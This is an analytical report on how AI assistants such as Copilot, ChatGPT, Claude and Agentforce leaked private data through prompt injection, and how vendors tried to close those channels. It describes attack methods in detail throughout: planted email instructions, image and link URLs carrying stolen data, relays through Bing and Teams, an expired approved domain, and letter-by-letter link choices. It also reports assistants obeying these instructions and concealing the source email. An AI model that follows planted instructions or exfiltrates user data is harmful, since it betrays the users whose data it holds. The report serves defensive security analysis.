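In January 2026, OpenAI described a fix that checks the exact URL instead of limiting ChatGPT to a short list of sites. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be able to visit most of the web, and it argues that a strict list would also produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records addresses it finds on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or picture, its software checks whether the exact address is in the crawler's index. If it is, ChatGPT loads the page or picture. If not, the software either prompts ChatGPT to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The warning includes the address, and the user can still open it.

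If the crawler found an address without seeing Nadia's conversation, the text in that address didn't come from her conversation. The stranger can't publish the full address in advance, because he doesn't yet know the price he wants to steal. OpenAI says only that a public address is much less likely to contain private data. That caution is sensible, since somebody may already have posted a private link by mistake.

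The check grew out of one that Rehberger noticed in December 2023. OpenAI hadn't published that check's rule, but researchers worked out parts of it from tests. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* reports that a site's main address usually passed but a subdomain usually didn't, probably because an attacker can put data in a subdomain's name. ChatGPT made exceptions for some sites, accepting any subdomain of google.com and any address on openai.com.

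Embrace The Red dates the main changes to about August 2025 and says that OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, explains them. The new design uses OpenAI's own index. Rehberger had guessed in 2023 that ChatGPT might be looking addresses up in Bing's index. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that, after an attack called ShadowLeak, OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them, with nothing added.

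ChatGPT was already checking addresses with a server in 2023, so the main improvement since then is the rule for which addresses pass. Outsiders can now work out which addresses should pass and test whether they do.

As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT makes an exception for an address in the user's own message and treats it as safe for the rest of that chat. Without this exception, Nadia would get a warning whenever she asked about a page that the crawler hadn't found. She may still get one for a new page, or for a private link that arrives in an email. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the warning appears, so it's hard to judge whether the new check has avoided the false alarms that OpenAI expected from a site list.

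OpenAI says that by March 2026 the check also covered page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Canvas (ChatGPT's workspace for documents and code) and the apps inside ChatGPT instead run in a sandbox that prompts the user for consent when it detects unexpected communication. Rehberger still worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature.

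The guarantee covers the text of an address but not the choice between addresses, so an attacker can still learn a little from which public page ChatGPT visits. Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. If an attacker used one public page for each digit from 0 to 9 to steal the number 48200, a ban on repeat visits would hide the second zero. The attacker could get around the ban with more work, by preparing a separate set of ten pages for each of the five positions.

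### Anthropic's rule against composed addresses

Anthropic released its web fetch tool to developers on 10 September 2025. The tool lets Claude read web pages and PDFs, but only at addresses that already appear in an accepted part of the conversation. The software around the model checks each requested address and refuses any others. This check doesn't rely on a crawler, so it also works for pages that aren't public.

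The table gives the accepted places in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the documentation.

| Where the address appears | Can Claude fetch it by default? |
|---|---|
| A user message | Yes |
| The result of a tool that the developer's own software runs | Yes |
| The result of an earlier web search or web fetch | Yes |
| Only in Claude's own output | No |
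| Only in the developer's standing instructions | No |
| Only in results from Anthropic's code execution, its connector service or its tool search | No |

The most important exclusion covers addresses that exist only in Claude's own output. Even if Claude obeys an instruction to add private data to an address, the tool won't open the resulting address. Willison considered this the most protective part of the design, and he found the same limit when he tested the Claude app at launch.

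The accepted places are less safe than they sound, because a stranger's text can count as the user's. Willison (2025) pointed out that a "user message" is a technical category, and that many applications paste emails or documents into it along with the user's question. This doesn't let the stranger add a secret to an address, but it lets them choose which ready-made addresses Claude may open.

By default, Claude may also fetch an address it wrote itself if a developer's tool returns that address. Suppose Nadia's assistant has a tool that runs code Claude has written. Claude writes a line of code that prints the stranger's address with 48200 at the end, and the tool returns the printed text. Claude may now fetch the address because it appears in a tool result. An error message that quotes Claude's text can have the same effect. Anthropic warns developers about both cases and lets them exclude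 a particular tool's results, or all such results, as sources of addresses Claude may fetch.

The tool also refuses any address that appears to contain a password or API key, unless the same secret was in the developer's instructions or the text of a user message. It refuses addresses longer than 250 characters, too. Even if all 250 characters were stolen data encoded in base64, they would hold fewer than 190 bytes.

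Developers can restrict Anthropic's web fetch tool to a list of sites or limit the number of fetches, but neither restriction is on by default. Anthropic says that an entry for a site covers its subdomains, and that an entry can name a single folder. It also warns that a letter from another alphabet can make a hostile site's name look identical to an approved site's name. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* still advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

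Willison (2026) reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had stopped the tool in the Claude app from following links in pages Claude had already fetched, after a researcher found a way to leak data through them. According to the November documentation for developers, the tool still accepts addresses from earlier fetches by default, though a developer can turn this off. A company that builds on the tool shouldn't assume that the app's stricter rule applies.

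### One request through four repairs

Suppose Nadia's assistant can open web pages, with the requests sent from the vendor's server. In his email, the stranger tells it to find the lowest rival quotation, add the figure to the end of an address on his website and open that page. The model follows the instruction and makes a tool call for the address ending in 48200. Each fix below is described as if it were the only one in place.

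**A site allowlist** on the page-opening tool stops the request because the list contains only her employer's website and an online forms service, not the stranger's site.

**A Content Security Policy** that allows only the same two sites doesn't stop the request, because her browser enforces the policy but the vendor's server sends the request.

**The public-address check** stops the automatic request because the crawler has never recorded the address ending in 48200, even if it has recorded the stranger's home page. If the assistant shows Nadia a warning and she approves the link, the price still reaches the stranger.

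**The rule against composed addresses** also stops it, because the complete address appears only in the model's output. The stranger's email contains the start of the address, and the rival's email contains the figure.

Small changes to the attack give different results. In the table's second row, the stranger has made his own form on the approved service, and the model adds the price to that form's address. In the third row, the model uses the original address for an image, which the chat window tries to load.

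| Request | Site allowlist | CSP | Public-address check | No composed addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool opens the stranger's site | Stopped | Gets through | Stopped unless Nadia approves | Stopped |
| Tool opens the stranger's form on an approved service | Gets through | Gets through | Stopped unless Nadia approves | Stopped |
| Chat window loads an image from the stranger's site | Gets through | Stopped | Stopped unless Nadia approves | Gets through |

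Checking whole addresses helps in the second row because the attacker can no longer get past the check by using a reputable site. The allowlist and the rule against composed addresses fail in the third row because they control only the page-opening tool there. OpenAI's check does better because it covers images as well as pages. A vendor could extend Anthropic's rule to images too, but the assistant would then be unable to show any picture whose address the model had to construct.

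### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a stricter version of ChatGPT for people who handle sensitive data. Willison (2026) reported on 5 June that it was reaching personal accounts, including free ones. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it wasn't meant for everyone, but that people at higher risk would find the loss of features worthwhile.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages when the mode is on, and these may be out of date or missing. It may not show images in its answers, and it can't download files to analyse. Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, don't work. Code in Canvas can't reach the network, even with the user's approval. Users can still upload files and generate images.

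Even with the public-address check, an attacker can learn something from which page ChatGPT chooses to load. Stored pages prevent this because the attacker's server receives no request when ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI already holds.

Connected apps remain the hardest part to fix. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps to leave on. OpenAI advises them not to let an agent write in any app, even a trusted one, unless they know who can see the result. That advice applies to the GitHub attack, in which Claude published a user's salary on a public page.

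Willison liked the design because fixed rules enforce it, so no AI model has to judge whether a request is safe. He also took it as a sign that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says that even in Lockdown Mode, data could still escape through apps or through techniques nobody has found yet, and planted instructions can still produce a wrong answer.

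### Default settings

Most people never change these settings, so the defaults determine how much protection they get. The dates below show when each default was last documented or reported.

| Product | Default | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, automatic page and image loading | Only addresses in OpenAI's public index, otherwise another site or a warning | January 2026 |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | Off | 3 December 2026 |
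| Codex tasks on OpenAI's servers | No internet for the agent, full access for setup scripts | May 2026 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Firewall on, with GitHub's recommended list | August 2026 |
| Claude web fetch tool for developers | No composed addresses, but no site list | 10 November 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | Outgoing web traffic only to listed sites | January 2026 |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Unapproved outside addresses blocked | From 8 September 2025 |
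| Messages from programs in Slack | Link previews on | August 2024 |

A setting in one product doesn't always apply to the same company's other products. Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT doesn't affect Codex's network access, so programmers have to check that separately.

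## How did data still get out after a fix?

Microsoft 365 Copilot already had a classifier to catch injections, a filter to remove external links and images from its answers, and a Content Security Policy when Aim Labs attacked it in January 2025. The attack, EchoLeak, got past all three. Since then, researchers have got data out of ChatGPT, Claude, Salesforce's Agentforce and several other products that already restricted where data could go.

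Some checks missed a notation or ran too late. Others worked as designed but approved a site or a set of addresses that an attacker could use.

### Copilot's filter missed a notation

A Markdown link usually has its address straight after the link's text. A reference-style link has a short label there instead, and the address appears beside the same label elsewhere in the document, which keeps long addresses out of the paragraphs. Images can use either notation.

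According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), Copilot displayed ordinary links only if they led to approved internal pages. Microsoft had forgotten to apply this check to reference-style links, and its image filter had the same gap. Copilot therefore still rendered reference-style links and images that pointed to unapproved addresses. The attack needed one click with a link and none with an image, but for the image version Aim Labs also had to get past the security policy, which it did through a relay at Microsoft Teams.

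The filter failed because it searched the model's text for only one way of writing an address. The renderer turns both notations into the same kind of HTML element, so checking the HTML covers both. Adding reference-style links to the old filter would have stopped the reported attack, but any third notation the renderer accepted could still have leaked data. Google AI Studio's leak in August 2024 may have had a similar cause, since Rehberger got data out by switching from a Markdown image to an HTML one.

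Aim Labs got past the classifier by addressing the email's instructions to its human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. The email also had sections on several subjects employees often ask about, such as taking leave, so that Copilot's search would find it for many ordinary questions. Another instruction told the recipient never to refer to the email, and Copilot's answer did not mention it.

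*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) named the technique LLM Scope Violation because an outsider's email made the model use data from other parts of its context. Willison didn't think this was a new pattern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers considered EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability. That claim is hard to accept because in 2023 Rehberger reported an image leak in ChatGPT that needed no click.

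Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings treated the flaw as exploitable without an account or any action from the user. In its FAQ on *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs says that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers, but that Copilot's default settings had very likely left most organisations exposed.

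### An image loaded before the sanitizer finished

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a later attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot through the page used to search a company's emails, meetings and files. As in Reprompt, the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link that contains the attacker's prompt. Copilot searches the mailbox and writes an HTML image whose address contains an email's title.

Microsoft used a sanitizer to put Copilot's answers inside a code block, which makes a browser show HTML as text. But Copilot displayed each answer while the model was still writing it, and the sanitizer ran only when the model had finished. The browser therefore requested an image in the answer before the sanitizer turned it into text.

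Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. GitLab Duo's line-by-line display had allowed a similar leak in early 2025.

Even an email's title can be worth stealing, because many services put login codes there. In Varonis' demonstration, the title that reached the attacker's server included a six-digit security code. Someone who already had the victim's password for the service that sent the code could use it to log in.

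Varonis recommends sanitizing the answer when it is displayed. Users wouldn't have to wait for the whole answer, because a chat window could show text as it arrives and hold back each image or link until its complete address has passed the check. This would delay images only slightly.

TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that Microsoft patched the flaw in June 2026. Varonis confirms the patch but doesn't say what Microsoft changed. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses: a link that could run a prompt, the early display, and a relay at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Fixing any one of them would have stopped the demonstrated attack, so Microsoft may not have fixed all three.

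### Approved sites passed the data on

Copilot's security policy stopped the browser from loading an image directly from the attacker's site, so in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak the researchers had to go through a site on Microsoft's approved list. Other products' approved sites had different weaknesses.

| Attack | Approved destination | How the attacker got the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft Teams | A Teams service passed the request to an outside address | Microsoft fixed the chain by June 2025 |
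| SearchLeak | Bing | Bing's image search fetched an outside address | Microsoft patched the chain in June 2026 |
| ForcedLeak | An expired domain | The researchers registered the domain | Salesforce corrected its list and restricted links |
| Superhuman | Google Docs | An attacker's Google Form saved the data | Superhuman issued a fix |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's programming service | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's account | Not stated |

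#### Teams and Bing fetched outside addresses

Bing lets people search with a picture by giving its web address, and Bing's server then fetches the picture to analyse it. In SearchLeak, the image in Copilot's answer pointed to this service and gave it an address that belonged to the attacker and included the email's title. The browser's policy allowed the image request because it went to Bing. Bing then requested the attacker's address from its own server, where the browser's policy has no effect.

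Security researchers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery, and it is much older than AI assistants. Bing had a good reason to fetch pictures for the public, but the chat window only needed to display images and should not have been allowed to send requests to that service.

Willison calls the Teams relay an open redirect, meaning a page that sends visitors on to any address they supply, but the case study *EchoLeak* describes a preview service that itself fetched the address. The second account makes more sense, because a browser also checks the destination of a redirect against the security policy, so a plain redirect to the attacker's site should have failed.

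In both attacks, the approval covered a group of related sites. Microsoft's policy accepted every subdomain of Bing and of Teams, including services that Copilot's display did not need. A policy can instead name a single subdomain or folder that holds only pictures, but that takes longer to set up, and somebody has to update it when the pictures move. Varonis advises companies to check their lists of approved sites for any that fetch addresses supplied by users.

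Bard had leaked data through a Google relay in 2023, so the risk was already publicly known. That relay was a program the attacker wrote and hosted at Google, while the Teams and Bing relays were Microsoft's own services. A reviewer who looked only for places where strangers can publish would have missed the Microsoft relays.

#### An approval outlived the domain's registration

Noma Security found ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that began with a sales enquiry form on a company's public website. An outsider could put instructions in an enquiry, and Agentforce followed them when an employee later asked about the enquiry. According to Willison, the instructions mixed a few harmless questions with a request for other customers' email addresses, which the agent put in an image URL.

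Salesforce's security policy blocked images from untrusted sites, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain and received the data in their own server log. The domain may have been safe when Salesforce approved it, and it became unsafe without any change to Salesforce's code.

Salesforce corrected the list and then stopped its agents from linking to unapproved sites. Both protections rely on an accurate list. If another domain approved for images and links expired, an attacker could buy it and receive data through either.

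#### A Google Form saved the emails

In the attack on Superhuman, a user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included a message from the attacker. Instructions in that message made the assistant put content from dozens of other emails, some with financial, legal or medical information, into image addresses that led to the attacker's Google Form. Google Forms can save an answer included in the address, even when the request is only meant to fetch an image. The attacker could then read the emails' content in the form's responses.

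Here the data never had to leave the approved site. Google stored it and showed it to the form's owner, so a check that stopped Google from forwarding requests would have made no difference. Willison gives Superhuman credit for treating the report as urgent and issuing a fix.

#### Anthropic's service accepted the attacker's key

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, limited its outgoing web traffic to listed sites by default. The list included Anthropic's API, which developers use to send requests and files to its models. In January 2026, PromptArmor put an API key for an attacker's account in the planted text. The agent used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the attacker could then download them.

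This channel could carry complete files, unlike an image address. Anthropic's network rule checked which site would receive the data, but not whose account it would go into. To close the channel without blocking Anthropic's service, the network software would have to reject keys that don't belong to the user. The same problem can arise with any approved site where strangers have accounts, such as a file storage service or a code host.

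Google's Antigravity made data theft even easier because its default list of allowed sites included a public request-logging site. Willison had warned in September 2025 that it is "a tricky proposition" to find sites that an attacker absolutely cannot use.

### The choice of address can carry data

Some fixes stop the model from writing new addresses but still let it choose among existing ones, and an attacker can learn something from the choice.

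GitHub's image service, Camo, used signed addresses, so Copilot Chat couldn't simply add stolen code to an image's address. In the CamoLeak attack, disclosed by Legit Security, the researcher prepared a signed address for each character and had Copilot load the matching images in order. Each image was blank, but the sequence of requests spelled out the private text. GitHub closed this channel by turning off images in Copilot Chat.

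ChatGPT went through a similar sequence. In the ShadowLeak attack, an email with hidden instructions made Deep Research, which had access to the user's Gmail, find sensitive messages and open a web address containing details from them. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its employees' computers could have missed it.

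OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as it had received them. In January 2026, Radware, the security company that discovered ShadowLeak, reported a way around this rule. The text Radware planted supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them one after another to spell out the data. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless they appeared in a public index or the user had supplied them.

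#### Claude spelled out a name by following links

Anthropic's rule against opening addresses that Claude had composed was stricter than the first ChatGPT fix, but it had a similar gap. Claude could still follow links on pages it had already fetched, and those pages might belong to an attacker.

In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul used this gap to get personal details out of the ordinary Claude app. The app can remember facts from earlier conversations, so it had access to private data even if the user hadn't connected a mailbox. Paul's website told Claude that before it could continue, it had to identify its user by looking up their profile in a directory, one letter at a time.

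The first page had a link for each letter. When Claude opened one, Paul's server recorded the letter and returned another page with links for the next letter. Claude didn't write any of the addresses, so the tool allowed every request. Paul got the user's name, home city and employer this way. His server showed the false directory only to visitors with Claude's user agent, which made the directory harder to find for a person checking the site.

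Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the app by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. To use the same method now, an attacker would have to get suitable pages into Claude's search results or persuade the user to paste in their addresses. The fix also limits ordinary browsing. If Nadia asks about a supplier's timber, Claude may find the supplier's home page but be unable to follow its link to the price list.

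#### How much a choice reveals

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a page has *N* links and Claude is equally likely to open any of them, its choice reveals log₂ *N* bits. With 26 links, one for each letter of the alphabet, that is about 4.7 bits.

Several choices together reveal more. After *k* choices from *N* links, the attacker can distinguish *N*ᵏ values, or *k* × log₂ *N* bits. For five choices from 26 links, that is 26⁵ = 11,881,376 values, more than the million possible six-digit codes.

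The table gives the smallest number of page requests that could carry each of two kinds of data, assuming that the 250-word email has 1,500 characters, all letters or spaces, and that the model can encode the text perfectly.

| Links per page | Bits per choice | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a 250-word email |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | About 7,130 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | About 2,150 |
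| 26 | 4.7 | 5 | About 1,520 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | About 720 |

If the model could write the image address itself, a single request could carry the whole email. Even under the tool's 250-character limit, an address filled with base64 would hold about 1,500 bits, roughly 320 times as much as a choice between 26 links. The fix therefore made stealing a mailbox impractical, but it didn't stop Paul from learning who the user was.

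Doubling the number of links on a page adds only one bit to what each choice of link can reveal, so limiting the number of requests is more effective than limiting the number of links. Ten choices from 26 links can reveal at most 47 bits, or just under six bytes. That is still enough for a login code, and a limit that low would also interrupt legitimate research.

These figures are also a poor measure of the data's value, because the attacker can ask the model to answer a question and reveal only the answer. One bit was enough for Bargury's question about a company's earnings. Preventing such a leak would require the software to stop private data from influencing which page the assistant opens, but an assistant often needs private data to choose a useful page.

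### ReLeak: one email and three channels

The repairs are hard to compare because most of these cases involve different products or starting points. The three ReLeak attacks, which Simonovich (2026) published in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026, are a closer comparison. They attacked the same product from the same injection source, an unread email, and came from the team that had found EchoLeak, Aim Labs, whose parent company had since become part of Cato Networks.

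Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that the team told Microsoft about the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. The last column below gives the shortest and longest possible times from report to patch, based on that range and the patch dates in Faisal's account.

| Outbound channel | What sent the data to the attacker | Patched in 2026 | Days from report to patch |
|---|---|---|---:|
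| Code run by Copilot | Copilot's sandbox | 17 September | 28–50 |
| Link in a saved file | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November | 83–105 |
| Image in the answer | Bing, after a request from the browser | 15 November | 87–109 |

Microsoft took at least 87 days to patch the image route, although researchers had been showing image leaks in its products since 2023. It patched the sandbox much sooner. Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical and later raised its score from 7.4 to 8.6, which may explain the difference. Microsoft made all the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

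#### Bing again

ReLeak's image route closely resembles SearchLeak's. In both attacks, Copilot puts private data in an image address, the browser loads the image through Bing, and Bing sends the data to the attacker's server. The attacks share this outbound channel but have different injection sources. Antipov, who also compares them, points out that SearchLeak needed a click.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* describes a Markdown image, while SearchLeak used an HTML image and relied on the browser loading it before the sanitizer finished. If Copilot normally displayed Markdown images from Bing, ReLeak didn't need that timing flaw.

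Microsoft had patched SearchLeak less than three months before the team reported ReLeak. It may have fixed the early display or the link that ran a prompt, but left Bing available as a relay. Or it may have blocked the image search service but missed another part of Bing that fetched addresses. Either fix would have stopped SearchLeak as Varonis demonstrated it, but left at least one route through Bing open.

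#### A file that leaked after the chat had ended

In the second attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with private data in a link, then saved the file in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. Microsoft's servers later processed the file and requested the link's address. According to Antipov, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

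This works much like a link preview, but it's harder to anticipate. A developer who checked every image and link in the chat window would have found nothing wrong, because the dangerous link was inside a file, and a security policy for the chat would not have applied. The leak could also have begun after the user closed Copilot.

One fix would be to check the links in a document before Copilot saves it. Another would be to stop the background software from requesting outside addresses in files an assistant has written. The second would cover formats the link check might not understand, but it could also disable legitimate features that load outside content. Public accounts report that Microsoft patched this route but don't specify how.

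#### A sandbox with an unexpected way out

The third attack made Copilot run code that sent data directly to an outside server. The code ran in a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, had no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found a way around that restriction. Agents built with two other Microsoft products can use the same code tool, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

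The relays used requests that the policy allowed, as when Copilot's display policy let the browser contact Bing. The sandbox, however, was supposed to allow no outside requests, and one got out anyway. An administrator who relied on the documentation would have had no reason to expect the leak.

On 6 August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described another escape from Copilot's sandbox. A malicious document gave the attacker a live connection to the victim's Copilot session, which let the attacker send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav calls it the first public case of this kind of control, although Reprompt had already let an attacker's server send Copilot new instructions based on its earlier answers.

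The ReLeak team also used AI agents to look for weaknesses. Under the researchers' direction, the agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and changed the next tests based on them. If attackers do the same, they may soon find unusual paths such as background file processing.

### Do these leaks refute channel repairs?

Faisal reports Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato blames Copilot's inability to reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. ReLeak lends this criticism some support, because all three attacks would have failed if Copilot had ignored the planted email. Instead, Microsoft needed three patches, the last 59 days after the first.

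The defences against injected instructions also failed. Aim Labs got past Microsoft's injection classifier in EchoLeak, and past Microsoft's protections again in all three ReLeak attacks. According to Punto Informatico, Copilot refused direct commands but could still mistake disguised instructions for legitimate requests. These cases therefore don't show that the classifier would have been enough if Microsoft had left the outbound channels open.

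The channel rules also blocked some routes. Copilot's security policy kept the browser from loading images directly from an attacker's site, so the researchers needed Teams and Bing. Claude's tool never opened an address that Claude had composed. In these cases the rules worked as designed, but the designers had approved too much or left something out. Of the three ReLeak attacks, only the sandbox leak broke a restriction meant to block all outside traffic.

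The repairs are therefore useful but incomplete. Covering every path is hard in a product like Copilot, because the paths include the chat window, saved files, previews, mail applications and any service that processes the assistant's output later. Faisal points out that Copilot's newer abilities to display images, write files and run code each gave data another way out. A team that adds a feature has to check what happens to the model's output after it leaves that feature, which may involve software that another team maintains.

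Blocking outside traffic by default for new tools and file processors would help with part of this, because a developer would have to approve each connection before data could leave through it. It wouldn't solve the Bing problem, because a public search engine has to fetch outside pages. Microsoft would need to keep Copilot's output from reaching the Bing services that fetch them.

An organisation can also rely less on finding every path out. Aim Labs notes that administrators can set Copilot to ignore emails from outside the company. This would have blocked EchoLeak and the three ReLeak attacks at the start, whichever channel they used, but Copilot would also ignore the price lists that Nadia's suppliers email her.
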